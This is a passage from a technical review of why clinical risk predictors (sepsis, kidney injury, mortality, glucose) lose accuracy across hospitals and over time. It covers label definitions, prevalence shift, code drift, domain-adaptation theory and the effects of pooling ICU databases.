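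Researchers have rarely measured this effect directly, because they would need to know what would have happened to each patient under the other hospital's policy. The best evidence is indirect. For example, Pardo and colleagues found that predictions of discharge, which depends on local rules, transferred poorly.

Readmission also depends on discharge policy, because a hospital that sends patients to the ward early will have more of them return. Moazemi and colleagues cite published ICU readmission rates from 0.14% to 14.5%. In their own data, 8% of the Boston patients and 20% of the Düsseldorf patients count as readmitted. These figures leave out anyone who returned after 48 hours but within 30 days, so they aren't ordinary readmission rates, but the difference is large enough to make the researchers' suspicion about discharge rules plausible.

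The symptom is predictions that are wrong mainly for patients near the point where doctors decide to treat. Adjusting all risks for the new hospital's overall event rate would not correct these errors.

### Different rules for the outcome

Changing the definition of the outcome can change a model's score even if the model and the patients stay the same. Dutta and colleagues scored the Epic model on 198,494 hospital visits using three official definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3 is common in research, SEP-1 is used for hospital quality reports, and the Adult Sepsis Event is used for public health surveillance.

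| Definition | Share of visits with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

Dutta and colleagues report the best performance for Sepsis-3, the definition they trained the model on, and its AUPRC is the highest. After dividing AUPRC by the share of visits with sepsis, however, SEP-1 ranks first at about 13, followed by Sepsis-3 at about 8 and the Adult Sepsis Event at about 6. AUROC gives the same ranking. Changing the sepsis definition could shift a hospital's AUROC by 0.09 even if its patients stayed the same.

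Even a single definition leaves room for interpretation. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection and organ failure but doesn't specify which marks the onset. In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) tested three interpretations of the onset on MIMIC-III: the time of organ failure, the time of suspected infection, and whichever came first. They found between 867 and 2,178 ICU admissions with sepsis, depending on the interpretation. A neural network's AUROC ranged from 0.793 to 0.856 across the three.

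Most of that gap came from differences in which patients remained in the data. Cohen and colleagues excluded patients whose sepsis began within four hours of admission, and each interpretation of that rule excluded different patients. When they applied the strictest exclusions throughout, the scores were 0.805 and 0.793.

A label can also depend on treatment. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* gives the example of albumin, an expensive fluid for patients with low blood pressure. Because of the cost, staff are more likely to enter a billing code for sepsis when they give albumin than when they give a cheaper fluid. A model trained on billing codes could learn that albumin predicts sepsis, and that pattern would fail in a hospital with different billing. Kidney injury labels depend on what a hospital charts. Doctors usually diagnose kidney injury from rising creatinine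 or falling urine output, so a hospital that doesn't chart urine every hour will record fewer cases.

In the Düsseldorf study, the labels may have differed between the training and test data. Moazemi and colleagues count patients who died in hospital as readmitted, but they describe the 100 Düsseldorf cases as patients who returned to the ICU. If few or none of the 100 had died, the network was trained partly to recognize dying patients but tested mainly on recognizing patients who would return to the ICU. Moazemi and colleagues don't report how many deaths either group contained.

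Labels computed from vital signs are easier to reproduce in other datasets, but they can be poor measures of illness. Devadiga and colleagues define shock by the shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure. A common threshold for adults is 0.7, and a person with a heart rate of 85 and a systolic pressure of 120 exceeds it. The model also receives heart rate and blood pressure as inputs, so part of its stability across time scales may come from predicting a ratio of the two.

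### A change in how common the event is

If an event becomes rarer but patients who have it look the same as before, a model can rank patients as well as ever and still give every one of them too high a risk. Bayes' rule shows by how much. In terms of odds, which are the risk divided by one minus the risk,

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

The likelihood ratio measures how much more often a given piece of evidence appears in patients with the event than in patients without the event. It stays the same when only the event rate changes.

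Suppose a model trained at a hospital where 20% of patients have the event predicts a 50% risk for a patient at a new hospital, where the rate is 5%.

1. The odds before the evidence at the old hospital are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25.
2. A risk of 50% means odds of 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.25 = 4.
3. The odds before the evidence at the new hospital are 0.05/0.95 = 0.0526.
4. The new odds are 0.0526 × 4 = 0.211, which is a risk of 0.211/1.211 = 17.4%.

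The same steps convert other predictions:

| Predicted at a 20% rate | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at a 5% rate | 2.3% | 5.0% | 17.4% | 45.7% |

The order of patients by risk never changes, but the uncorrected risks can be far too high on average. Suppose the evidence is a single finding, present in 40% of patients with the event and 10% of those without. The model gives a risk of 50% to patients with the finding and 14% to everyone else. Among 1,000 patients at the new hospital, the predicted risks add up to 184 events, but only 50 occur.

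Results at the Mass General Brigham hospitals roughly fit this pattern. Sepsis, by the Sepsis-3 definition, occurred in 3.9% of visits to the academic centers and 0.9% of visits to two small rural hospitals. AUROC was almost the same (0.88 and 0.89), but AUPRC fell from 0.25 at the academic centers to 0.12 at the rural hospitals.

Training methods can create the same problem. Moazemi and colleagues repeated the readmission cases, which were rarer, until they made up half of the training examples. For a network trained this way, a predicted risk of 50% means only that the patient's risk is average. If the network worked perfectly, the real risk would be about 8% in the Boston group and 20% in the Düsseldorf group.

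### Drift within one hospital

A model can get worse even within the same hospital, as Fernández-Narro's MIMIC-IV mortality models did across the hospital's switch in diagnosis codes. The death rate stayed at about 2.9%, so a change in prevalence can't be the cause. However, the frequency of each group of codes changed, as did the strength of some groups' association with death. Heart and circulation procedures became less common in the records after the switch and imaging became more common, probably because the new system classifies some of the same care under different headings.

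The reported p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03 overstate the evidence for this break. To protect privacy, MIMIC-IV gives only a three-year period for each admission, so Fernández-Narro had to estimate the year and could be off by one either way. Grouping the data by three-year periods led to the same conclusions. But the statistical test treats twelve successive years as independent, and any two measures that each changed once around 2014 would pass it. The models also used only codes and basic facts such as age, so the study provides little evidence about how forecasts based on vital signs would drift.

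Changes in record keeping can affect outcome labels as well as inputs. Cohen and colleagues report that MIMIC-III contains few records of antibiotics from before 2004, so a rule that needs antibiotics to identify sepsis would miss most cases from those years. They therefore used only patients from the hospital's newer record system.

Drift is easiest to recognize when scores are plotted by date. A sudden drop suggests a new code system, device or policy, while a slow decline fits a gradual change in patients or care. Dutta and colleagues plotted weekly scores for a model trained on patients from early 2023 and found no decline over almost six months in 2024. A comparison between hospitals can also contain drift. The Düsseldorf patients entered intensive care between 2017 and 2020, at least four years after the last patient in MIMIC-III, so the network was tested on a later period as well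 as at a different hospital.

### Sensor noise and delay

Like the autoregressive models of Lu and colleagues, a forecaster that extends the recent slope magnifies sensor noise. Suppose it draws a line from the first to the last reading in a 30-minute window and extends it for another 30 minutes. The forecast is then twice the last reading minus the first. If each reading has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error in the forecast from noise alone is

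$$\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2}\,\sigma \approx 2.2\,\sigma.$$

A difference in sensor noise can make a predictor fail on new patients even if glucose behaves identically in both groups. Suppose a model predicts glucose one step ahead by extending the line through the last two readings. If the sensor's errors are typically 5 mg/dL and independent between readings, they add about 11 mg/dL of error to the prediction. If they are typically 10 mg/dL, they add about 22, whereas repeating the last reading would add only 10. A model trained on the cleaner sensor therefore relies on the slope more than it should when it is used with the noisier one.

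Delay causes a different error. Glucose sensors measure the fluid under the skin, which lags behind the blood by several minutes. If a new sensor lags 5 minutes more than the one in the training data and glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL per minute, its reading will be 10 mg/dL too high, so a wearer at 70 mg/dL appears to be at 80. When glucose rises at the same rate, the reading is 10 mg/dL too low, so the errors can average close to zero even though every low-glucose warning comes late.

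Many databases store a laboratory result under the time of the blood draw, although the result may reach staff an hour later. A model tested on such records uses results that would not yet be available at the bedside, so its performance drops when it goes into use.

There is little direct evidence on how noise and delay affect transfer. In the closest test, Kim and colleagues trained a network to recognize activities from motion sensors on the body and then removed some of the sensors. Accuracy was 85% with a tenth of the sensors missing and 50% with half missing. These numbers don't apply to glucose or blood pressure, because the task wasn't medical and losing a sensor is a cruder fault than noise or delay.

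### What an average score hides

Overall scores are least likely to reveal failures in small groups, and they can be high because most cases are easy. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, 68% of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and very few of these patients had sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.89 over all visits, but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department and 0.74 among those whom triage nurses classed as most urgent. A hospital that tested the same model only on admitted patients might conclude that it had failed to transfer, even though only the choice of patients had changed.

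Averaging over regions can also hide differences in performance. When Kim and colleagues trained an ordinary network to predict death on three regions of eICU and tested it on the fourth, the AUROC averaged 0.80 but ranged from 0.77 in the West to 0.85 in the Northeast.

A change in prevalence alone does not affect AUROC. Sensor delay can have little effect on overall RMSE, because delayed readings are still accurate when glucose is steady, which is most of the time. Treatment differences may also not show up in an average if they affect only patients near a decision threshold. But a unit error in an important input usually affects nearly every patient, so the overall score drops sharply.

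### Which causes can the data distinguish?

Some causes can be detected in the target inputs before any outcomes are known. Histograms show wrong units and values outside the source range, measurement counts show a different schedule, and plots by date show breaks in record keeping. But inputs alone can't show whether a difference matters. Kessler and colleagues found that the most statistically significant difference in patient characteristics was in height, which the readmission network doesn't use.

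Outcomes from the target dataset can also reveal a change in prevalence. If nothing else has changed, adjusting the predicted risks with Bayes' rule corrects them at every risk level. If some risks are still wrong after this adjustment, the same inputs now lead to different outcomes.

Patient records alone may not show why a predictor fails at a new hospital, because a different treatment policy, a different labeling rule and an unrecorded difference between patients can all produce the same recorded inputs and outcomes. To test the labeling rule, researchers can apply both hospitals' definitions to one group of patients, as Dutta and colleagues did with three definitions of sepsis. Separating the effect of treatment policy from that of unrecorded patient differences requires treatment records and assumptions about why doctors chose each treatment. Similarly, a noisy glucose sensor and a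 patient with unstable glucose produce much the same curve, so researchers need blood samples to tell them apart.

Researchers can learn more about why a predictor fails by changing one thing at a time than by comparing two data sets. In the Düsseldorf case, they could delete Boston measurements until the gaps matched those in Düsseldorf, then rerun the network on the Boston patients. If its AUROC stayed near 0.8, the gaps would not be the main cause of the failure. Neither paper reports such a test.

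## Does a predictor transfer better when it uses less information about its training data?

A predictor transfers better when it leaves out information specific to its source, such as the item codes of one hospital's record system. There is much less evidence that leaving out other information helps. Small models sometimes perform more consistently on new data, but they can also fail badly. Ignoring the geometry of the data manifold has no clear connection with transfer.

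### Three meanings of "little information"

A predictor could use little information about its training data in at least three senses:

- It learns no geometry. The Hermite predictor estimates nothing about the surface its source windows lie on, and needs only the surface's dimension.
- It is small, with few inputs or parameters. The universal autoregressive glucose model forecasts from six readings with six weights.
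- Its inputs carry no site-specific detail. Researchers might merge two hospitals' codes for heart rate, for example, so that a model can't tell which code staff used.

None of these properties implies the others. The Hermite predictor learns no geometry, but it keeps every training window and its outcome, about 5,500 pairs if it trains on all 25 children in set J. Measured by what it stores, it uses all the available information about its source. Mhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that it needs more training data than FARL, which learned from 24 windows of one patient's readings. A logistic regression on one hospital's billing codes stores far less than the Hermite predictor but depends entirely on local habits.

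### The Ben-David bound

The best-known theory of transfer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns models that answer yes or no for each patient. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of rules that a training method can choose from, and let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the shares of source and target patients that rule $h$ gets wrong. For every rule in $\mathcal{H}$,

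$$\varepsilon_T(h) \leq \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The middle term measures how different the two groups of patients look to the rules in $\mathcal{H}$. Take any two rules and find the share of patients on whom they disagree, once in the source and once in the target. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two shares, over all pairs of rules. The last term is the best joint error,

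$$\lambda = \min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\,[\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)],$$

which is small only if some single rule works well in both places.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the rule with the lowest joint error. On the target, the error rate of $h$ is at most the error rate of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens for at most a fraction $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$ of patients. Adding these terms gives the bound.

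A simpler model has fewer rules to choose from. Removing rules can't increase the divergence, because it is a maximum over pairs of rules, and can't reduce the joint error, because that is a minimum over the same rules. If two hospitals label identical patients differently, no choice of $\mathcal{H}$ will contain a rule that matches both hospitals' labels.

An invented example shows both effects. Lactate is high in 30% of source patients and 40% of target patients. Staff take cultures from 80% of source patients and 20% of target patients, regardless of lactate. The source hospital labels a patient as septic if lactate is high and staff took a culture. One model uses only lactate, and the other uses both lactate and whether staff took a culture. Each model uses the rule that gives the lowest error on source patients.

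| Target's sepsis rule | Model's inputs | Source error | Half the divergence | Joint error | Bound | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lactate | Lactate | 6% | 10% | 6% | 22% | 0% |
| High lactate | Lactate, culture | 0% | 60% | 6% | 66% | 32% |
| High lactate and culture | Lactate | 6% | 10% | 32% | 48% | 32% |
| High lactate and culture | Lactate, culture | 0% | 60% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

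Leaving out the cultures removes every target error if the target hospital ignores cultures, but causes every target error if the hospital uses them. The bound is lower for the smaller model in both cases, so it limits the worst case but can't be used to choose between the two models.

A hospital can estimate the divergence without knowing any outcomes. Ben-David and colleagues show that a closely related measure can be estimated from how well a classifier tells source patients from target patients. But *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating the joint error, the term that captures differences in labeling and treatment, usually takes at least some labeled target data.

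Estimating the divergence from a limited sample adds another term,

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of patients from each place, $1-\delta$ is the confidence level, and $v$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the rules are. For linear rules, $v$ is the number of inputs plus one. With 52 inputs, 10,000 patients from each hospital and 95% confidence, this term is about 1.3. No error rate can exceed 1, so the guarantee is empty. With a single input it is about 0.26. Simplicity therefore makes the bound easier to use, but clinical neural networks are far too flexible for it to give a useful number.

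The relevant factor is the range of functions a method can produce, not whether it ignores the geometry of the manifold. A weighted sum over thousands of stored windows can produce a very wide range. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) points out that the bound covers only binary classification, so it also doesn't apply directly to glucose values.

### Lifting a function from one data space to another

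Mhaskar and O'Dowd, two of the mathematicians behind the Hermite and sphere methods, have a theory closer to the original claim about manifolds. In *Local transfer learning from one data space to another* (2023), they study when a function learned on one data space can be carried over, or "lifted", to another. Data spaces generalize manifolds, and each has a distance, a way of measuring how much of the space a region fills, and a set of waves from which to build functions.

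To lift a function $f$, they split it into the source's waves, convert each of these into a combination of the target's waves, and add up the results:

$$\mathcal{E}(f)(x) = \lim_{n\to\infty}\sum_{j,k} H\!\left(\frac{\ell_{j,k}}{n}\right) A_{j,k}\,\hat f(k)\,\phi_j(x).$$

Here $x$ is a point in the target space, $\hat f(k)$ is the amount of source wave $k$ in $f$, and $\phi_j$ is target wave $j$. The connection coefficient $A_{j,k}$ measures how much source wave $k$ contributes to target wave $j$. The joint eigenvalues $\ell_{j,k}$ determine when the smooth cutoff $H$ includes each pair of waves in the sum.

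Mhaskar and O'Dowd prove that if $f$ is known only on part of the source space and is smooth enough there, the lifted function exists at target points that are far enough from the rest of the source space. The user has to supply the joint distance that measures how far apart points of the two spaces are. In their worked example, both spaces are the same interval but have different waves, and a function known within a distance $r_0$ of some point lifts to everything within $7r_0/8$ of that point.

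Lifting can also reduce smoothness. If $f$ has smoothness $\gamma$, the lifted function has smoothness $\gamma - (Q - q_2)$. The exponent $Q$ limits how fast the sum of connected waves can grow, and $q_2$ describes how little of the source lies close to any one target point. In the worked example both exponents are 1, so the lifted function is as smooth as $f$.

The theory therefore requires a lot of information about how the two spaces correspond. For example, suppose $f(\theta) = \cos\theta$ on a source circle, and each point on a target circle corresponds to the source point a quarter turn further on. The lifted function is then $-\sin\theta$. If the data are spread evenly around both circles, the two input distributions are identical, so no amount of unlabeled data is enough to identify the quarter turn.

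A glucose sensor with an extra 5-minute delay poses a similar problem. Each of its windows corresponds to the one an undelayed sensor would have shown 5 minutes earlier, and someone has to know this to adjust the forecast. Even with the right correspondence, the theorem establishes only that the lifted function exists and how smooth it is, not that target patients' outcomes follow it.

This casts doubt on the claim that a predictor can move to another manifold because it uses so little information about its original one. In this theory, moving between manifolds requires the waves of both and a map between them, which is much more information than the Hermite predictor uses.

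### Merging codes that mean the same thing

Researchers have built this kind of correspondence by hand for hospital records. The hospital behind MIMIC-III replaced its record system in 2008, and its measurements got new codes. Heart rate, for example, went from item 211 to item 220045. The public data don't show the dates of care, but for *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues obtained permission to use the real years. They used the first 24 hours of data from 21,877 ICU stays to predict which patients would die in the ICU. For each test year, they retrained each model on all earlier years.

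The AUROC of a random forest (an average of many decision trees) fell by as much as 0.29 from its first test year when the model used the 181 raw codes. Nestor and colleagues then used expert knowledge to merge the codes into 68 clinical concepts, such as heart rate, with common units. With these concepts, the largest fall was 0.06, and the average AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.85.

The number of inputs explains little of this. Nestor and colleagues also reduced the raw data to 68 numbers per hour with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of measurements that vary most. Models did worse with these 68 components than with the raw codes, which gave them 543 numbers per hour. The comparison between the components and the clinical concepts is slightly uneven, because the models received three numbers for each concept (its value, whether staff had just measured it, and the time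 since they last did), or 204 per hour.

They got similarly poor results with UMAP, which learns the shape of the surface on which data lie. This somewhat supports the idea that geometry learned from a source can hurt transfer. But the raw codes, which involved no learned geometry, also failed.

Merging codes helps in a way that fits the Ben-David bound, by reducing the divergence between old and new patients' data. With raw codes, a rule could tell the two groups apart just by checking which codes were filled in, so the divergence was as large as possible. Merging hides the record system but keeps the heart rate. It also removes some medical detail by combining finger-stick, serum and whole-blood glucose, but this seems to have done little harm. When Nestor and colleagues split patients at random, regardless of date, the random forest scored 0.86 with merged codes and 0.82 with raw ones.

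The models received less detail, but they also relied on knowledge from outside the training data, because somebody had to know that codes 211 and 220045 both mean heart rate. So the improvement didn't come only from using less information. Matching codes automatically by their text descriptions helped logistic regression and one of the two neural networks somewhat, but the other network and the random forest still transferred poorly.

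### Equal models that rely on different cues

Removing an input doesn't always remove the information in it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied a neural network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Their data came from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained 15 versions of the network, using five random starting points for each of three closely related designs.

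Kidney injury is about equally common at all hours in these records, but staff usually measure creatinine in the morning, so a test at another hour is a warning sign. Among time points with a creatinine measurement, the rate of kidney injury was 6.2% between midnight and 6 a.m. and 9.2% between 6 p.m. and midnight.

To test how much the models relied on such habits, D'Amour and colleagues moved each patient's record to a different time of day and removed blood tests outside a basic panel. For predictions originally made between midnight and 6 a.m., the 15 models' prevalence-adjusted AUPRC ranged from 34.4 to 35.6 before the changes and from 32.3 to 34.3 after both. The average loss and the increase in spread were both modest.

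Individual decisions differed more. The researchers compared two models with the same design and training data but different random starting points. When they moved early-morning records to the evening and removed the extra tests, one model withdrew 1,700 warnings and the other 1,663, but only 646 of these were the same. The models have the same number of inputs and parameters, so these counts can't explain why they respond to different cues. A hospital could not have used the held-out scores to choose between them.

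D'Amour and colleagues also trained a model without the time of day as an input. It scored 36.8 overall, slightly above the best of the other 15, so the input wasn't needed for accuracy. But they could still recover the time of day from the model's internal state with 85% accuracy, presumably because the pattern of tests reveals it. They don't report how this model performed on the altered records.

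Small linear models have the same weakness when several inputs carry nearly the same information. In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues predicted eye pressure from age, sex, body-mass index and 129 genetic variants. They built 1,000 versions of the model, each using a different selection from groups of closely correlated variants. Errors differed much more from version to version on people outside the British training group, and a version's score on British people barely predicted its score on the others (a correlation of 0.13).

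### Deep models that traveled from Korea to Boston

The most striking evidence against the idea that simpler models transfer better comes from Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*. At Ilsan Hospital in South Korea, they trained three deep neural networks and two simpler models, including XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. They then tested all five without retraining at a second Korean hospital, in Chuncheon, and on MIMIC-IV. The table gives AUROCs for predictions made at different times before the onset of kidney injury.

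| Model | Ilsan, 0 h | Chuncheon, 0 h | Chuncheon, 72 h | MIMIC-IV, 0 h | MIMIC-IV, 48 h | MIMIC-IV, 72 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.950 | 0.864 | 0.631 | 0.956 | 0.851 | 0.599 |
| Convolutional network | 0.961 | 0.818 | 0.759 | 0.963 | 0.877 | 0.648 |
| Transformer | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.776 | 0.962 | 0.900 | 0.713 |
| XGBoost | 0.899 | 0.824 | 0.799 | 0.686 | 0.668 | 0.673 |
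| Logistic regression | 0.841 | 0.796 | 0.779 | 0.630 | 0.612 | 0.620 |

At the 0-hour horizon on MIMIC-IV, the deep models scored 0.956 to 0.963 and XGBoost scored 0.686. Lee and colleagues suggest that modeling changes over time helps deep networks generalize. But the advantage depends heavily on the horizon. At 72 hours, both simpler models beat every deep model in Chuncheon, and on MIMIC-IV only the transformer still beat XGBoost.

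A 0-hour model comes close to diagnosing kidney injury. Lee and colleagues identify the injury mainly by a rise in creatinine above its lowest value in the previous 48 hours, and creatinine is one of the 51 inputs. A model that receives the whole series up to onset can learn to recognize this rise, which should work in any hospital.

The models received these inputs in different forms. The recurrent network and the transformer got each measurement with its time, and the convolutional network got an hourly series with markers for missing values. Lee and colleagues state only that the simpler models used the same set of variables. If those models got a single value for each variable, they couldn't detect a rise in creatinine. Their scores on MIMIC-IV hardly change with the horizon, as one would expect in that case.

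The choice of patients may matter even more. Patients with kidney injury had to have at least 72 hours of data before onset, while patients without it needed a stay of only 24 hours. In MIMIC-IV, three quarters of stays lasted 2.5 days or less. Ranking patients only by the length of their record at the 0-hour horizon would therefore give an AUROC of at least 0.79, above XGBoost's 0.686. The deep models could infer this length from their inputs, and they had trained on patients selected by the same rule.

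This would help explain why all three deep models did slightly better in a Boston ICU than at the hospital whose data they were trained on, where stays were longer and record length was less revealing. It also fits the decline at longer horizons, since removing the last 72 hours removes most of the difference in length. Lee and colleagues don't test this explanation, but a simple test would be to give XGBoost the record length and the recent change in creatinine. They also didn't train any models on MIMIC-IV, so the results don't show how large any model's transfer gap was.

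### Comparisons with the same inputs

Nestor and colleagues compare simple and complex models more fairly, because all four of their models used the same measurements. The inputs don't match perfectly, since three of the models need missing values filled in beforehand, while the fourth, GRU-D, handles them itself. The table gives each model's AUROC for predicting death, averaged over the test years, and its largest drop from the first test year.

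| Model | Average, raw codes | Largest fall, raw codes | Average, merged codes | Largest fall, merged codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (recurrent network) | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

With merged codes, logistic regression's performance fell least, and both neural networks were less accurate than either simpler model. A hospital would probably still prefer the random forest, which lost more but had the highest average. With raw codes, logistic regression again fell least, but its average of 0.64 was the lowest of the four. Merging the codes raised every model's average by 0.04 to 0.17. This was also a change within one hospital, so it provides little evidence about differences in patients or treatment.

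Models of similar complexity can also transfer differently, as two of the neural networks did in the surgical forecasts between Seoul and Irvine.

A more principled way to use fewer inputs is to choose them for their causal role. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) presents cDEEP, a model that uses only the variables it identifies as direct causes of the outcome. If hospitals differ only because something has changed the other variables, the effect of the direct causes stays the same, and cDEEP has the best possible worst-case performance. But a version that also used all the other variables transferred better. The two results are compatible because the hospitals in a test are rarely the worst case, and variables that don't cause the outcome can still carry information about a patient that the measured causes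 miss. The larger version was also fine-tuned from the smaller one, so some of its advantage may come from the additional training.

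## Does training on many data sets improve transfer?

A predictor trained on several data sets usually transfers better than one trained on a single data set picked at random. In the most complete test in intensive care, pooling three databases cut the average transfer gap by about half. But a model trained only on the largest of the three did about as well, and a model trained on the target hospital's own patients did better than either. Newer models pretrained on hundreds of thousands of ICU stays may do better than simple pooling, though the evidence is still limited.

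### One model for 23 new hospitals

Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, ran an early test of pooling on 50,106 stays at 46 eICU hospitals. They trained a logistic regression on 23 of the hospitals to predict in-hospital death from 82 inputs, mostly measurements from the first day in the ICU, and tested it separately at each of the other 23.

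In cross-validation on the training hospitals, the model's AUROC was 0.854. At the new hospitals it was slightly lower on average but ranged from 0.688 to 0.933. Part of this range is due to chance, since at a hospital with 500 patients and 50 deaths, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.85 is about 0.07 either way. Chance could explain the highest score but probably not the lowest. Calibration also varied. At one hospital 44% fewer patients died than the model predicted, and at another 43% more did. Rescaling each new hospital's inputs by its own averages made no noticeable difference.

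Johnson and colleagues also measured how many local patients a hospital would need to match the pooled model. At the largest test hospital, they set aside 500 patients for testing and trained a local model on the others, adding 200 at a time. The pooled model had an AUROC of 0.849. The local model started at 0.614 and reached only 0.796 after 2,400 patients, so the hospital would need more than 2,400 local patients to match the pooled model. Results were similar at two other hospitals.

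The local model was a rather weak baseline, however. If about 10% of patients die, 200 patients include only 20 deaths, very few for fitting 82 weights. A local model with ten well-chosen inputs might have caught up sooner. Transfer between eICU hospitals is also fairly easy, as Liang and colleagues found.

### Pooling four databases

Rockenschaub and colleagues ran a harder test. They started with 334,812 stays from four databases in three countries and kept 311,400. Each database served in turn as the target. For each outcome, they trained one network on the target, one on each of the other databases, one on the other three together, and one on all four. The three-database pool excluded the target and contained no other data set from the same hospital. The table gives AUROCs for their gated recurrent network, which processes a record hour by hour. The two single-source columns give the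 average and the best AUROC of the three models trained on one other database.

| Outcome and target | Trained on target | Single source, average | Single source, best | Other three pooled | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, AmsterdamUMCdb | 0.839 | 0.798 | 0.825 | 0.827 | 0.842 |
| Death, HiRID | 0.859 | 0.785 | 0.808 | 0.785 | 0.864 |
| Death, eICU | 0.856 | 0.776 | 0.821 | 0.828 | 0.850 |
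| Death, MIMIC-IV | 0.869 | 0.797 | 0.848 | 0.839 | 0.869 |
| Kidney injury, AmsterdamUMCdb | 0.885 | 0.818 | 0.884 | 0.856 | 0.899 |
| Kidney injury, HiRID | 0.826 | 0.687 | 0.709 | 0.683 | 0.815 |
| Kidney injury, eICU | 0.875 | 0.719 | 0.842 | 0.804 | 0.863 |
| Kidney injury, MIMIC-IV | 0.876 | 0.752 | 0.848 | 0.835 | 0.873 |
| Sepsis, AmsterdamUMCdb | 0.753 | 0.707 | 0.723 | 0.742 | 0.808 |
| Sepsis, HiRID | 0.785 | 0.696 | 0.722 | 0.746 | 0.801 |
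| Sepsis, eICU | 0.741 | 0.631 | 0.697 | 0.711 | 0.744 |
| Sepsis, MIMIC-IV | 0.816 | 0.698 | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.831 |

The average transfer gap is 0.093 for models trained on a single source and 0.045 for pooled models. The largest single-source gaps, both 0.235, occur when the kidney-injury model is trained on HiRID and tested on eICU or MIMIC-IV. Rockenschaub and colleagues conclude that pooled models do roughly as well as the best single source. That is true on average, but the result varies by task. The pooled model beats the best single source on all four targets for sepsis, on none for kidney injury, and on two for death.

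A hospital can't know in advance which source will turn out best, which is a reason to pool them. But training on only the largest other database works almost as well on average. That database is eICU for three of the targets and MIMIC-IV for eICU itself. Over the 12 comparisons, this choice gives an average AUROC of 0.784, against 0.787 for pooling. Pooling is better by 0.033 for sepsis, worse by 0.021 for kidney injury, and about the same for death.

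Sepsis prediction may benefit most from pooling because cases are scarce. Amsterdam has 764 and HiRID 1,986, while eICU alone has over 62,000 cases of kidney injury. The databases' different rules for suspected infection may also contribute, since a pooled model is trained on examples of each. For kidney injury, the weighting of the pool may do some harm. Rockenschaub and colleagues say they minimize the databases' average error, weighting each database equally. A stay in Amsterdam then counts about nine times as much as a stay in eICU, even though eICU is usually the better source.

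Pooling helped least on HiRID, where the pooled model predicted death and kidney injury no better than the average single-source model. One possible reason is the way urine output is recorded. HiRID records the hourly rate directly, while Rockenschaub and colleagues had to calculate it for the other three databases by dividing each volume by the time since the last measurement. Since kidney injury labels depend partly on urine output, the same label may mean something slightly different in HiRID. Adding more databases that differ from HiRID in the same way won't correct this. Including HiRID's own patients in the pool raised the AUROC from 0.683 to 0.815.

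The models trained on the target data set beat the pooled ones in all 12 comparisons, sometimes narrowly. The local model for predicting death in Amsterdam was trained on about 6,700 stays, so the pooled data were less useful than that many local stays. This is compatible with the result from Johnson and colleagues, whose local model had only 2,400. The local scores may be a little too high, though. Some databases don't identify which stays belong to the same person, and Rockenschaub and colleagues appear to have split the data by stay. Their MIMIC-IV cohort has 75,652 stays from 53,090 patients, so some people were probably in both the training and test data.

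A hospital with its own data can also add it to the pool. This helped most for sepsis in Amsterdam, where the AUROC rose from 0.753 with local data alone to 0.808 with all four databases. For death and kidney injury, which had more local cases, pooling changed the AUROC by at most 0.014 in either direction.

The pooled models ranked patients well but often overestimated risk at the new hospital, even after Rockenschaub and colleagues had recalibrated them on held-out patients from the training databases.

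### Training objectives that reward consistency

Ordinary pooled training minimizes the average error, and a model can do that by relying on cues that work in only some of the hospitals. Researchers have designed other objectives to discourage this. Variance risk extrapolation (VREx) adds a penalty when the model's error differs between databases. If $L_e$ is the average error on database $e$ and there are $K$ databases, training minimizes

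$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{e=1}^{K} L_e + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(L_1,\ldots,L_K),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose one model has errors of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 on three databases, and another has errors of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.35. The first model has the lower average error (0.30 against 0.34) and does better on two of the three databases. Suppose also that training minimizes the average error plus $\lambda$ times the variance of the errors. With $\lambda = 1$, the first model still has the lower total (0.307 against 0.340). With $\lambda = 100$, the totals are 0.967 and 0.347, so the second model has the lower total because its errors vary less. Rockenschaub and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ between 100 and 10,000.

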